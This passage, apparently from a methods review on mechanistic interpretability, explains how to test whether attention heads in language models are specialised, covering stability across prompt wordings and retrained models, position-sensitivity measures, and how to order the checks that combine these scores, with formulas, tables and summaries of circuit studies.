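Suppose the averages for several wordings have a standard deviation of 0.12, e has a standard deviation of 0.5, and there are 25 items. The observed variance is 0.0144, and noise accounts for 0.25/25 = 0.01 of it. The remaining 0.0044 implies a true standard deviation between wordings of about 0.07. If each wording had used its own 25 items, the variation between items would also count as noise. If that variation also had a standard deviation of 0.5, noise alone would produce a variance of 0.02, more than the observed 0.0144, and there would be no evidence that wording mattered.

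Zero ablation gives the same result each time on the same prompt, so e then contains only the interaction between items and wordings. Resample ablation adds noise because its result depends on the partner prompt. Repeating it with several partners for each item and wording shows how much noise it adds.

### Do the same heads matter when the prompt changes?

Wu, Tonin and Cevher found much larger differences between wordings than Méloux and colleagues did. They took 1,000 subject–verb agreement sentences from several templates and identified a circuit in GPT-2 small for each one. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. Wu and colleagues report that circuits also depended on the template in the year task, in IOI and in another small model, Pythia-160M.

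The two studies probably differ because one compared circuits for single sentences and the other compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. If every dataset contains a similar mix of templates, the averaged circuits will look alike even if each template uses its own edges. The strongest split also appeared in subject–verb agreement, the task that Méloux and colleagues left out. Because averaging can hide differences between templates, a stability test has reason to calculate E for each template first.

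Wu, Tonin and Cevher also tested whether models trained to have very few nonzero weights would use one circuit for all templates. Overlap between templates rose as the weights became sparser, but so did overlap between unrelated tasks, in one case to a comparable level. Similarly, a head that the model needs for every task will have a stable effect under every paraphrase, so stability is evidence of specialisation only if the head is also selective.

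Changing a prompt's format has a bigger effect than changing its words. Davidson and colleagues compared instructions with worked examples using function vectors. A function vector is the sum of a few heads' average outputs, and adding it to the model's running state can make the model do a task that the prompt doesn't specify. They scored heads by patching on up to 50 datasets and took the top 20 for each prompt format. In two 3-billion-parameter Llama models, the two lists shared seven heads, a Jaccard index of 0.21. In two 8-billion-parameter models, they shared four, an index of 0.11. Random lists of 20 from the larger models' 1,024 heads would share about 0.4 heads on average, so the overlap is larger than chance but small.

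By contrast, the top heads hardly changed between short and long instructions. So in these models, rewording an instruction leaves the important heads mostly the same, while replacing it with examples brings in mostly different ones. Part of the difference may come from the measurement, since the corrupted prompts for examples had shuffled answers, while those for instructions were uninformative text. The lists of top heads may also understate what the two formats have in common. When Davidson and colleagues built function vectors for examples from the heads they had found with instructions, accuracy mostly fell less than when they built function vectors for instructions from the heads they had found with examples. A head can therefore carry information about the task under examples without ranking in the top 20 for them.

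Yang and colleagues made the same comparison in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found far more overlap. They studied "lexical task heads", whose output describes the task in words, and identified them by converting each head's output directly into scores for every token in the vocabulary. For antonym questions, some heads gave high scores to "opposite" and "reverse" rather than to the antonym itself. On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt used instructions or examples.

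They then copied the average output of these heads into prompts such as "Japan:", which don't state the task. Outputs taken from five differently worded instructions and from worked examples raised accuracy by similar amounts, but outputs taken from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not. Across 17 tasks, the heads could restore between 10% and 90% of the model's performance.

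The results of 73% and four heads in 20 are compatible because the two studies selected heads differently. Davidson and colleagues ranked heads by causal effect and used one list for all tasks. Yang and colleagues selected heads for each task by the words they promote, with a lenient rule that a head qualified if at least one of its ten highest-scoring tokens matched a list of task words in at least 10% of prompts. Some heads evidently write the same description of the task under either format, while others that strongly affect the answer depend on the format.

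One lexical task head also shows why stability and selectivity need separate tests. It promotes words for "cities" when the question is about capitals and words for "companies" when it is about who makes a product. The head is stable across wordings of each task but works on more than one task, much like the general-purpose heads found by examining ordinary text.

### Stable effects and stable outputs

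A head can affect the answer under every prompt format and still produce a different output in each. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this with seven relations between words, such as antonym, plural, and cause and effect. They presented each relation as worked examples in English, worked examples in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions, with 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format. The models were Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

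The study ranked the heads in two ways. The causal ranking was based on how much the probability of the right answer rose when a head's average output from normal prompts was copied into prompts with scrambled examples. The other ranking used representational similarity analysis, which compares a head's outputs on every pair of prompts and checks whether pairs about the same relation are more alike, whatever their format. A head that encodes "antonym" the same way in all three formats scores high.

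The two rankings shared no top-five heads in any of the four models. For the two smaller models, the table shows how many heads the rankings share further down the lists, and how many two random lists would share.

| Heads taken from each list | Shared in Llama 3.1 8B | Expected by chance | Shared in Qwen 2.5 7B | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.5 |
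| 50 | 12 | 2.4 | 15 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 28 | 9.8 | 39 | 12.8 |

The strongest heads on each measure are different, but longer lists overlap three to five times as much as expected by chance. The conclusion that the two kinds of head are distinct therefore holds best for the top-ranked heads.

As a check, Opiełka and colleagues copied outputs from one format into another, such as from open questions into multiple choice. The same causal heads ranked highest, so these heads matter in more than one format. Their outputs still depend heavily on the format. For the same relation, the sum of their outputs under open questions was almost at right angles to the sum under multiple choice.

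The researchers added these sums to a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the sum from English antonym examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The sum from multiple-choice antonym questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because multiple-choice answers begin with one. Outputs from the heads chosen for consistent encoding raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points when taken from English examples and by 35 points when taken from multiple-choice questions. These heads generally had smaller effects than the causal heads when the formats matched, but their effects carried over better to other formats.

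A stability test based only on E would pass a causal head that contributes in every format, even if it supplies "antonym, English" in one and "antonym, bracket first" in another. To detect this, the researcher can also compare the head's output vectors across wordings, or copy its output from one wording into another and check whether the model still produces the answer. Consistent encoding is not evidence of importance, since the heads that encoded each relation most consistently were not the ones whose outputs mattered most for the answer.

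### Stress tests on attention

Researchers can also test whether a head keeps attending to the right place when a prompt changes. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, did this for heads that seem to resolve ambiguous words. In "She liked the marinated lamb", the word "marinated" shows that "lamb" means meat, and replacing it with "friendly" changes the meaning to the animal. They looked for heads that attend from "lamb" to this cue word in two Pythia models, with 14 million and 410 million parameters.

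Two of the smaller model's 24 heads, both in the same layer, stood out. One gave the cue 76% of its attention on average. In these sentences the cue always comes right before the ambiguous word, so the first stress test compared each head's attention to the cue with its attention to the previous word in general. Both heads exceeded that baseline at some points in training, but by the end only the stronger one did so significantly.

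The second test separated the cue from the ambiguous word, as in "friendly sort of lamb". The stronger head now attended mainly to "of", so it was largely a previous-token head, while the other still attended to "friendly". The third test changed the cue to a verb, as in "He swung the bat". Neither head handled this well, and almost entirely different sets of heads attended to verb cues and noun cues. If only the original sentences had been tested, both heads would have looked like general disambiguation heads.

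The larger model, with 384 heads, did contain heads that attended to the cue in all these conditions. Rivière and Trott scored each head by averaging its standardised scores on the tests and on how closely its attention tracked the model's progress during training. They then disabled the six highest-scoring heads and compared the effect with that of disabling other heads in the same layers. They measured performance as the share of variation in human judgements of word meaning that the model's internal distances explained. Performance was normally 0.52, and disabling the chosen heads lowered it by about 0.001 more than disabling the controls did, with no difference in the model's best layer. In the smaller model, whose heads failed the stress tests, the extra drop was 0.03 from a normal level of 0.15.

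So the heads with more stable attention had the smaller effect. Rivière and Trott suggest that the larger model may spread the work across heads that can replace one another. They measured the effect of disabling heads only on the original sentences, because they had no human ratings for the altered ones. The stress tests therefore show which heads attend stably, but not whether any head's effect is stable.

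Another stress test changes where the relevant information appears. In *Expert Heads*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters questions that needed two documents to answer, mixed with eight irrelevant ones. They placed the two relevant documents at nine different points in the list, for 5,000 questions. A head passed at one placement if it gave both relevant documents more attention than any irrelevant one in more than 60% of the questions, and if its attention to them was in the top 10% among the heads that met this first condition. They called a head that passed at all nine placements an "expert head".

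Only 12 to 18 of the 784 to 1,024 heads in each model qualified. The rule is strict because it uses the worst-case placement. Many more heads attended to the relevant documents when those documents came first or last, so a rule that required passing at just one placement would be much easier to meet. The expert heads were also more active when the model answered correctly.

A further check combined the votes of five of these heads to pick out relevant documents. With attention measured from the question in Llama 3 8B, the heads identified 88% of the right documents on the dataset used to find them and 82% on a different one. On a third dataset they scored 73%, below the 77% of a standard retrieval model. The heads' attention therefore transfers to new questions as well as new placements, though not equally well on every dataset. This work does not measure how removing the heads affects the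 answers, so, like the Pythia tests, it concerns where heads attend rather than E.

### Building stability into the search

Most methods find important heads with one set of prompts and test them on paraphrases afterwards. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, propose a method called Spectral Circuit Analysis that uses paraphrases from the start and needs no corrupted prompts to rank heads. For each question i, it takes M paraphrases and averages the gradient of the model's loss, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly:

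ḡᵢ = (1/M) Σⱼ ∇L(xᵢⱼ)

Here xᵢⱼ is paraphrase j of question i. The average over M paraphrases keeps what they share, while the parts that differ at random shrink in proportion to 1/√M, so 16 paraphrases reduce them to a quarter of their size. This works only if the differences are independent. If all 16 begin with "What time", the part of the gradient due to that phrase will not shrink.

The method then takes the averaged gradients for all the questions and looks at one layer's heads at a time. A singular value decomposition finds the directions in which the gradients are strongest, and the method keeps enough directions to cover 95% of their total squared size. It scores each head by multiplying two numbers:

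score(h) = consistency of the layer × share of head h

To measure consistency, the method scales each question's gradient for the layer's weights to length 1, averages these gradients, and takes the length of the average. The result is 1 if all the gradients point in the same direction and close to 0 if they cancel out. The share is how much of the retained directions falls on the head's own weights, adjusted for the number of weights.

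Zhang and colleagues report results comparable to or better than EAP and its variants on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the ten top-ranked heads all belonged to the known circuit. The method can also sort heads by how widely tasks share them.

The search can find candidate heads that depend less on one wording, but it doesn't test whether a head is stable. It averages over paraphrases before calculating consistency, so the consistency factor compares different questions, not different wordings of one question. All heads in a layer also receive the same factor. A head that matters a great deal in half the wordings and not at all in the other half could therefore score as well as one with a moderate effect in all of them. The researcher still has to ablate the selected heads under each wording, preferably with wordings the search did not use.

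### What an unstable effect means

A head with an E of 1.5 in one wording and 0.1 in another may be specific to the first template, but the difference could have other causes.

The model may have failed the task under the second wording. E is then small for every head, as it is on control tasks where the model scores near chance. Yang and colleagues found that prompts that led to wrong answers activated fewer lexical task heads, and activated them less strongly, than prompts that led to right ones. Copying in the heads' average output from successful prompts, and scaling it up, repaired some of the failures. In those cases the heads still worked, but the wording had not activated them enough. The first check is therefore to compare the model's accuracy and normal score across wordings, and to recalculate E using only the items it answers correctly in both.

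A model that succeeds at both wordings may use different heads for the second. In that case, ablating the group of heads used for each wording should do a lot of damage both times, even though the groups differ. For example, removing one head might lower the model's score by 1.5 on the first wording and 0.1 on the second, while removing another lowers it by 0.1 and 1.4. The first head might still specialise in the computation, but the model uses it for only some phrasings. A backup head that compensates under one wording but not the other would produce a similar pattern, so the researcher should also remove both heads together in each wording.

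Copying the head's output from the first wording into the second helps distinguish these cases. If the head is tied to the first template, its normal output in the second wording will lack the information about the answer, but the copied output may still supply it. If its normal output already contains this information and E is low, other components are probably making the head redundant. The copied output can also have the opposite of the intended effect. Wu, Tonin and Cevher describe a circuit that was patched from one sentence into another to encourage plural verbs but encouraged singular ones instead.

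Their more radical answer is to define a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This could help predict where an intervention will work. But it would make the stability test circular, because any wording that changed the important heads would count as a different task, so every head would be stable by definition. For a claim about specialisation, it is better to define the task in advance by its question and answer, then report the templates within which the head is stable. "Specialised in clock times when the prompt asks a direct question" is narrower than "specialised in clock times", but still useful if it holds for new direct questions.

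### Stability across retrained models

Stability can also mean that a similar head appears when someone trains the same kind of model again from a different random starting point. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 designs of small language model, with 50 copies of each two-, four- or eight-layer design and five copies of each 12-layer design.

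Heads have no fixed identity across copies, so the third head in one copy has no special relation to the third head in another. The researchers therefore took each head in one copy and compared its attention pattern with that of every head in the same layer of another copy. They kept the best match and averaged its similarity over the other copies:

stability(h) = average over copies of [ max over heads g in the same layer of similarity(h, g) ]

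In an eight-layer model, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in layer 5. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models, and differed most from their neighbours. Stability fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and it rose when training used a form of weight decay, which keeps weights small.

Bali and colleagues found that, in the deeper layers, the less stable heads were more important to the model than the others in their layer, so instability of this kind does not mean that a head is unimportant. They measured how similar the heads' attention was, not how similar their effects were. Their method also allows several heads to match the same counterpart, so a high score doesn't guarantee that each head has its own equivalent.

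Paraphrases test whether the label "specialised" applies to new prompts in the same model. A head could have the same effect under every paraphrase but no counterpart in a retrained copy of the model, or it could have a counterpart in the copy but an effect that varies across paraphrases. Applying the label to a retrained model, or to a newer version trained from scratch, requires a new search and new ablations.

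## How is position sensitivity tested?

A head runs at every token of a prompt, but its output may affect the answer at only a few of them. The position sensitivity test keeps the task family and wording fixed, removes the head's output at one token at a time, and compares the resulting values of E. A head's position here means the token whose running vector it adds to, not the token it attends to. For example, if a head attends to a name near the start of a sentence and writes to the last token, its position is the last token.

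### Finding the decision token

When the answer is a single token, the decision token is the last token of the prompt, such as "in" in "The Eiffel Tower is in". In a chat prompt, a few fixed formatting tokens follow the user's text, so the decision token is usually one of those rather than the user's final question mark.

Longer answers need more care because the right and wrong answers may begin with the same tokens. Suppose a tokenizer splits 4:15 into "4", ":" and "15", and the researcher compares it with the wrong answer 4:45. Both begin with "4" and ":", so the decision token is the colon, and the logit difference at the end of the prompt is zero whichever head the researcher removes. If the wrong answer were 5:15, the decision token would be the last prompt token. The decision token therefore depends on which error the researcher wants to study.

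A translated sentence has no such obvious point of choice. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, call this the token position problem. They gave models five example translations followed by a new sentence to translate. For each prompt c they built a corrupted version c̃, whose examples were either translations into a mixture of languages or unrelated sentences in the right language. They then fed the model the correct translation y, one token at a time, after each prompt and chose the position where the two sets of predictions differed most:

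i* = argmaxᵢ KL( P(· | c, y up to i) ‖ P(· | c̃, y up to i) )

"y up to i" is the part of the translation before position i, and KL is the same divergence used to measure how well copy suppression explained a head. They patched every head at i* and recorded how much the probability of the correct next token rose. The two corruptions disturb different things, so the rule can pick one token for the choice of language and another for the meaning of the same sentence.

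Only 5 to 10 heads stood out for each corruption across 20 translation directions. In Gemma-3-12B, the top 5% of heads for language and the top 5% for meaning overlapped with a Jaccard index of only 0.13. The rule selects the token where the corruption matters most, so effects measured there will be larger than at a typical token. It also doesn't test whether the heads matter elsewhere in the sentence. They probably do, since adding their average outputs at every generated token let the model translate about as well as with written instructions.

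An answer can also contain several decisions, each with its own decision token. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) treats each output digit of an addition task this way in small transformers. It pairs inputs that need different operations at one digit, swaps the output of one component at that position, and counts how often the predicted digit changes. Swapping the attention layer's output usually changed the digit more often than swapping the feed-forward layer's. At the hundreds digit, the feed-forward layer had the larger effect in three of the four designs. A single position test averaged over the whole answer would have hidden this difference. The experiment swapped whole attention layers, so it doesn't show which heads were responsible.

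### Patching one head at one token

Once the decision token is known, the researcher patches the head at each token in turn to see how E varies along the prompt. Wessel patched heads in this way, each at the position where it seemed to have its effect, and left all other heads and positions unmodified.

Wessel also used two controls that suit any position test. One copied the heads' outputs from a prompt with the same rule but different random words, which shows whether the outputs carry the rule or particular words. The other patched an equal number of randomly chosen heads at the same positions. Without this control, a large effect at a token might mean only that the token is a sensitive place to intervene.

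A researcher can also separate where a head reads from what it writes. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, does this at single colon and comma tokens. Replacing the head's query at one of these tokens changes what the head looks for. Replacing the keys of the image tokens changes what it can match. Replacing its output changes what it adds to the residual stream. The study tests each of the model's 1,152 heads one at a time. Its control heads are chosen at random from the same layer as the heads they are compared with.

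Patching each head separately at each token position takes 57,600 runs per prompt for a model with 1,152 heads and a 50-token prompt. Testing only five heads that have already passed a selectivity screen reduces this to 250.

### Lining up positions across prompts

Averaging E over prompts makes sense only if position t plays the same role in each prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to align positions across prompts. In full alignment, every prompt comes from one template and has the same number of tokens, as in "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model completes with two more digits. In partial alignment, the researcher picks a few tokens that every prompt contains, such as the second mention of a repeated name, and ignores the other tokens.

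Their own method splits each prompt into spans with labels such as "subject" or "starting year", and calls the list of labels a schema. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another then count as one position although they differ in length. Haklay and colleagues score the connections between components. For a single head, the same idea gives

E(h, span) = average over x of [ sum over tokens t in the span of E(h, t, x) ]

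where E(h, t, x) is the effect of removing head h at token t of prompt x.

The best spans depend on how the target model handles the prompt. Haklay and colleagues had a language model write the schemas, and in the year task it put all four digits of the starting year into one span. When they also gave it the tokens that most affected the target model's answer, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as human experts had. Among small circuits, those based on the revised schema reproduced the target model's behaviour better. Of the three language models they tried, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet applied schemas reliably enough to use.

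To find a circuit, every prompt must have its spans in the same order, because a circuit shows which position sends information to which. The order can vary when measuring a head's average effect in each span, so a researcher can compare a clock-time question that begins with the starting time to a paraphrase that ends with it, as long as both contain the same labelled parts.

The replacement value needs alignment too. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used mean ablation at particular tokens to study how GPT-2 small picks out the right name. They averaged a head's output separately for each sentence template, because the same token position can hold a verb in one template and a preposition in another. An average over all the templates would have removed grammatical information along with the information they were studying.

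### The share of the effect at the decision token

If r runs over a set of labelled positions that together cover the prompt, and d is the decision token, the simplest measure of concentration is

share(h) = |E(h, d)| / Σᵣ |E(h, r)|

A share of 1 means the head matters only at the decision token, and a share of 0 means it matters only at other positions. The table gives invented effects for four heads on prompts where only an earlier name and the decision token matter.

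| Head | E at the name | E at the decision token | Sum of the two | E when removed at all positions | Share at the decision token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| B | −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.50 |

Head A meets the formula's assumptions, but Head B helps at one position and hurts at the other. Dividing Head B's effect at the decision token by its effect at all positions would give 5. A share can't be more than 1, so the formula uses absolute values.

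Heads C and D show why the effects of removing a head at single positions need not add up to the effect of removing it everywhere. Head C writes nearly the same information at both positions, and later heads can use either copy. Removing one copy has little effect, but removing both has an effect of 1.0, so the share of 1.00 is misleading because it comes from a small remainder. Head D writes two pieces of information that are useful only together, so removing either one causes most of the total effect and removing the other as well adds little.

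The same problem arises between heads. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) patches heads that help a model reassemble a word from its pieces. One head alone closed 17% of the gap between the corrupted and normal results, and two others together closed 7%. Patching all three together closed 39%, more than the 24% obtained by adding the separate results.

A researcher should therefore report the all-position effect next to the profile. If this effect is close to the sum of the single-position effects, the share can be interpreted directly. If it is much larger, as for head C, the next step is to remove the head's output at groups of positions.

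Prompt length also affects the share. Suppose a head has an effect of 0.5 at the decision token and 0.01 at each of the 49 other tokens. The small effects sum to 0.49, so the decision token's share is only about 0.5, although its effect is 50 times the effect at any other token. Setting a minimum size for E at each position, as with the selectivity ratio, prevents this.

Haklay and colleagues measured how much these issues matter for the name task in GPT-2 small. They ranked the connections between components twice, first letting positive and negative scores at different positions cancel, then adding up their absolute values. Among the top 1% of connections, the two rankings differed on 17.1%, while repeating one method on different samples of the data changed only 3.9%. Ranking connections by their largest score at any position, instead of by the sum over positions, made a similar difference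 (17.5% against 3.6%), because small effects at many tokens had outweighed a large effect at one. These scores were gradient estimates, so exact patching might give different numbers. But E measured at all positions can misrank heads, and a search that starts from it may drop a strongly position-sensitive head before testing it at individual positions.

### Restoring a head at the prompt or the answer

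Quirke tested position in the opposite direction. For heads that the ablation screen had selected, Quirke zeroed the head's output at every token, then put its normal output back at only the prompt positions or only the answer positions. The result is a recovery fraction:

recovery(P) = (damage with the head removed everywhere − damage left after restoring it at P) / damage with the head removed everywhere

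The table gives some of the results. L23H12 is head 12 in layer 23, counting from 0.

| Model and family | Restored | Recovery at prompt positions | Recovery at answer positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, maths | L23H12 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Qwen, times | L0H0 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Qwen, times | all five selected heads | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama, digits | L14H12 | 0.10 | 1.19 |
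| Llama, digits | all five selected heads | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | −0.02 |

Restoring only the second half of the prompt gives 0.82 for L0H0 and 1.02 for L25H12, so the first half seems to matter little for either head.

Most single heads act mainly at either the prompt or the answer positions. Restoring L23H12 at the answer positions repairs all the damage, while restoring it at the prompt positions repairs almost none. L0H0 shows the reverse pattern. Both first-layer heads in the table act during the prompt. This is unsurprising because a first-layer head's only input is the tokens themselves, and later layers still have to compute the answer. But L25H12 also acts during the prompt, so a head's layer doesn't reliably predict at which positions it acts.

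Restoring a head at the prompt positions leaves it missing at the answer positions. If the two sets of positions don't overlap and together cover the whole text, then

recovery(prompt) = 1 − (damage from removing the head at the answer only / damage from removing it everywhere)

For Qwen's five time heads, the two recoveries add up to 1.20. The formula implies that removing the heads at the answer alone causes 28% of the full damage, and removing them at the prompt alone causes 52%. The other 20% appears only when they are removed at both places, so the heads' work at the two places partly overlaps. Quirke's group of heads also mixes different kinds of head. L0H0 acts at the prompt, while L21H2 has a recovery of 1.00 at the answer, so the group result describes neither of them.

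Restoration at "answer positions" is not quite the strict test, because an answer can have several tokens and a head might matter only for the later ones. Quirke describes the answer positions as those used to score or generate the answer, which should include the last prompt token. Anyone repeating the test should state that this token is included, because if it were grouped with the prompt, a head that acts at the decision token would look as if it acted during the prompt.

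A clean position-sensitivity result does not show that a head is specialised. L23H12 acts at the position where the model outputs the answer, but in the larger follow-up test, removing it harmed clock-time questions about as often as arithmetic. Quirke interprets the head as supporting the correct answer token locally, without carrying out arithmetic.

### Different decisions use different heads

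Experiments on whole layers also provide evidence that effects concentrate near the last token. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B chooses between a small reward soon and a larger one later. When they patched whole components on 71 pairs of prompts, layer 24 had a larger effect than any other attention layer.

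They then looked at the four formatting tokens between the user's turn and the model's reply. Using principal component analysis, they compared the model's internal states on prompts where it went on to choose the early reward with those where it chose the late one. The two groups overlapped heavily at the first of these tokens but were cleanly separated by the fourth. They conclude that attention turns information about time into a choice at this boundary.

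This fits the idea of a decision token, but it is weak evidence for any particular head. The separation shows where the information becomes visible, but not where removing attention would change the choice. A layer's effect may come from one head or from many. The same tokens also carry unrelated information. Rios-Sialer and colleagues could use them to predict, with 95% accuracy over a range of layers, how reliable a chain of reasoning was. Much of what the model has computed collects at the last few tokens, so a readable signal there doesn't identify a specialised head.

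*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) gives much finer-grained evidence. Qwen3-14B read hospital discharge summaries and assigned diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651. It writes a code such as N18.9 as one token per character, so Saha Roy could treat each character as a separate decision. The first letter picks a broad clinical area, the "chapter". Each later character narrows the choice, and sometimes distinguishes the code from a similar one that the model mentioned earlier in its reasoning.

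For each kind of decision, Saha Roy replaced heads' outputs with their averages at the one token where the model made the choice. Doing this to the best 8 of 1,600 heads removed 62% of the model's preference for its chapter letter, 78% of its preference for a later character, and 63% of its preference for the character that ruled out a similar code. Doing it to 8 random heads had almost no effect. One head in the last layer ranked first for all three decisions, but the other top heads differed. The heads most specific to ruling out a similar code ranked near the bottom for the other two decisions.

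These rankings needed a correction that applies to any position test. Saha Roy repeated the measurement at tokens of ordinary prose, where the model was deciding nothing about codes, and still found 309 heads with a reliably positive effect and 282 with a negative one. Some heads matter at nearly every token. Saha Roy therefore subtracted each head's effect at these neutral tokens from its effect at the decisions:

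decision-specific effect(h) = effect at decision tokens − effect at neutral tokens

Position sensitivity can be scored by subtracting a head's effect at neutral tokens from its effect at the decision. A head with an effect of 0.30 at the decision and 0.28 at neutral tokens scores 0.02, although its raw effect at the decision looks large. This correction requires neutral tokens inside the generated text, so it doesn't work for a short question with a one-word answer.

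A different set of heads, in the middle layers, mattered before the model reached the code. Saha Roy cut the reasoning off at earlier points and appended a few words that forced the model to name a code immediately. In 36% of 2,064 chapter decisions, this drew out the chapter that the model later wrote, typically 7 tokens before the letter. The table shows how much of the model's preference in this forced answer disappeared when Saha Roy removed 16 heads of each kind at two places. A value above 1 means that the preference reversed.

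| Heads removed | Over the 64 tokens ending at the earliest such point | At the appended words only |
|---|---|---|
| Heads active during the reasoning | 1.32 | 0.48 |
| Heads active when writing the code | 0.16 | 1.01 |

Each set of heads matters mostly at its own position. However, the chapter can be extracted before it is settled, and the heads that write the code make the final choice. When Saha Roy removed the reasoning heads but left the model's original text in place, the preference at the letter fell only 23% as much as the forced answer had, presumably because the model could read its own reasoning.

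The work is limited evidence about specialised heads in general. The model was poor at coding (an F1 score of 0.168, where 1 is perfect), so the effects reflect the heads that influenced its choices, whether or not those choices were correct. A second reasoning model showed a similar overall pattern but used different heads.

### Specialised heads at earlier tokens

The strict version of the test requires the effect to fall at the decision token. The best-known objection comes from the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues mapped in 2022. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The circuit has 26 heads, and Wang and colleagues specified the token at which each one works.

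| Kind of head | Acts at | Attends mainly to | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition (4 heads) | "to" | second "John" | Turns the name movers away from "John" |
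| Name mover (3 heads) | "to" | "Mary" | Copies "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover (2 heads) | "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover (8 heads) | "to" | Varies | Copies the name if the name movers are missing |

Seventeen of the 26 heads act at the decision token, "to", and the other nine act earlier in the sentence. Wang and colleagues worked backwards to find them, looking first for heads at "to" that directly changed the scores of the two names, then for heads that changed what those heads attended to, and so on. The first step alone would have found only the name movers and the heads that counteract them.

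Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences that carried a different signal about where the first "John" stood. This reduced the model's preference for "Mary" by at least 88% as much as the same intervention on the later S-inhibition heads. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place caused less than 8% of that drop. The earlier heads therefore pass the later ones information about where the repeated name first appeared, and hardly any about which name it was.

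A duplicate-token head fails the strict test however selective and stable it is, because its effect falls at the second "John". The model predicts from the vector at the last token, so a head that acts at an earlier token can affect the answer only if a later head carries its information there. Requiring the effect to fall at the decision token therefore biases the test towards heads in later layers that write the answer, and some of those do a general job. The three name movers, for example, copy almost any name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues ran names through the part of these heads that writes output, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

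The strict test can also underestimate the importance of heads at the decision token. When the name movers are missing, the backup heads take over at the same token, so E could be small at "to", even though the answer emerges there.

GPT-2 small is an old and tiny model, and its known circuit is incomplete. The circuit reproduces 87% of the model's preference for the right name, and Wang and colleagues found that removing certain combinations of heads made the circuit and the full model behave very differently from each other. But a few clear cases of useful heads at earlier tokens are enough to support the objection, and there are such cases in newer models too.

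Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave Gemma-2 9B sums with answers that were one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and then asked for 3+3. With 16 examples, the model gave the intended answer 86% of the time. Six heads at the final "=" were necessary for this. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those from ordinary sums, the model went back to normal addition every time, whereas replacing six random heads had little effect. Tracing back from the six, they found other heads that act at each example's answer and attend to the "=" just before it. They infer that these heads register the difference between the expected answer and the one shown, which the six heads then retrieve. They found the same arrangement in two Llama models and, less clearly, in Mistral.

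The strict test would reject the heads at the example answers, although the unusual rule enters the computation through them. For most claims about specialisation, it is better to ask whether the effect concentrates at any identifiable position and to report which:

peak share(h) = maxᵣ |E(h, r)| / Σᵣ |E(h, r)|

Suppose a duplicate-token head has effects of 0.05 at the first "John", 0.05 at "went", 0.80 at the second "John" and 0.10 at "to". Its share at the decision token, "to", is 0.10, but its peak share is 0.80, at the second "John". The share at the decision token makes the head look unimportant or unfocused, but the peak share correctly shows that its effect is concentrated at one position.

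The looser test is easier to pass by accident. With four positions the peak share can't fall below 0.25, and taking the maximum favours whichever position happened to score highest. The researcher should choose the position on one set of prompts and measure the share on another. The position also has to be defined by a rule that applies to new prompts, such as "the second mention of the repeated name", and not by an index such as "token 14", because a paraphrase can move the name to a different index. If the head acts at the second mention in every wording, the position claim has also passed a stability test.

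The strict version is still right when the claim is that a head chooses or writes the answer. The looser version is enough for a claim that a head helps with clock-time questions, but Quirke's result for L0H0 is too coarse to settle even that, because it shows only that the head acts mainly in the second half of the prompt. Restoring the head separately at the starting time, the number of hours, and the word that says whether to add or subtract would show whether its effect has an identifiable position or is spread across the question.

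## How are the three scores combined into a verdict?

The three tests use different scales, and a head can do well on one and badly on another. Researchers have no agreed rule for combining the scores into a verdict. The procedure below draws on practices from several studies. The order of its steps matters because some scores can't be interpreted until an earlier check has passed.

### The order of the steps

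The researcher first writes down the claim, the target family, the control families, the wordings, the labelled positions and a cut-off for each score. If they make these choices after seeing the results, almost any head can pass some version of the tests.

The next step is to divide the prompts into two sets, one for screening all the heads and picking candidates, and the other for computing every score used in the verdict. Using separate prompts removes the advantage that the top-ranked heads gained by chance in the screen.

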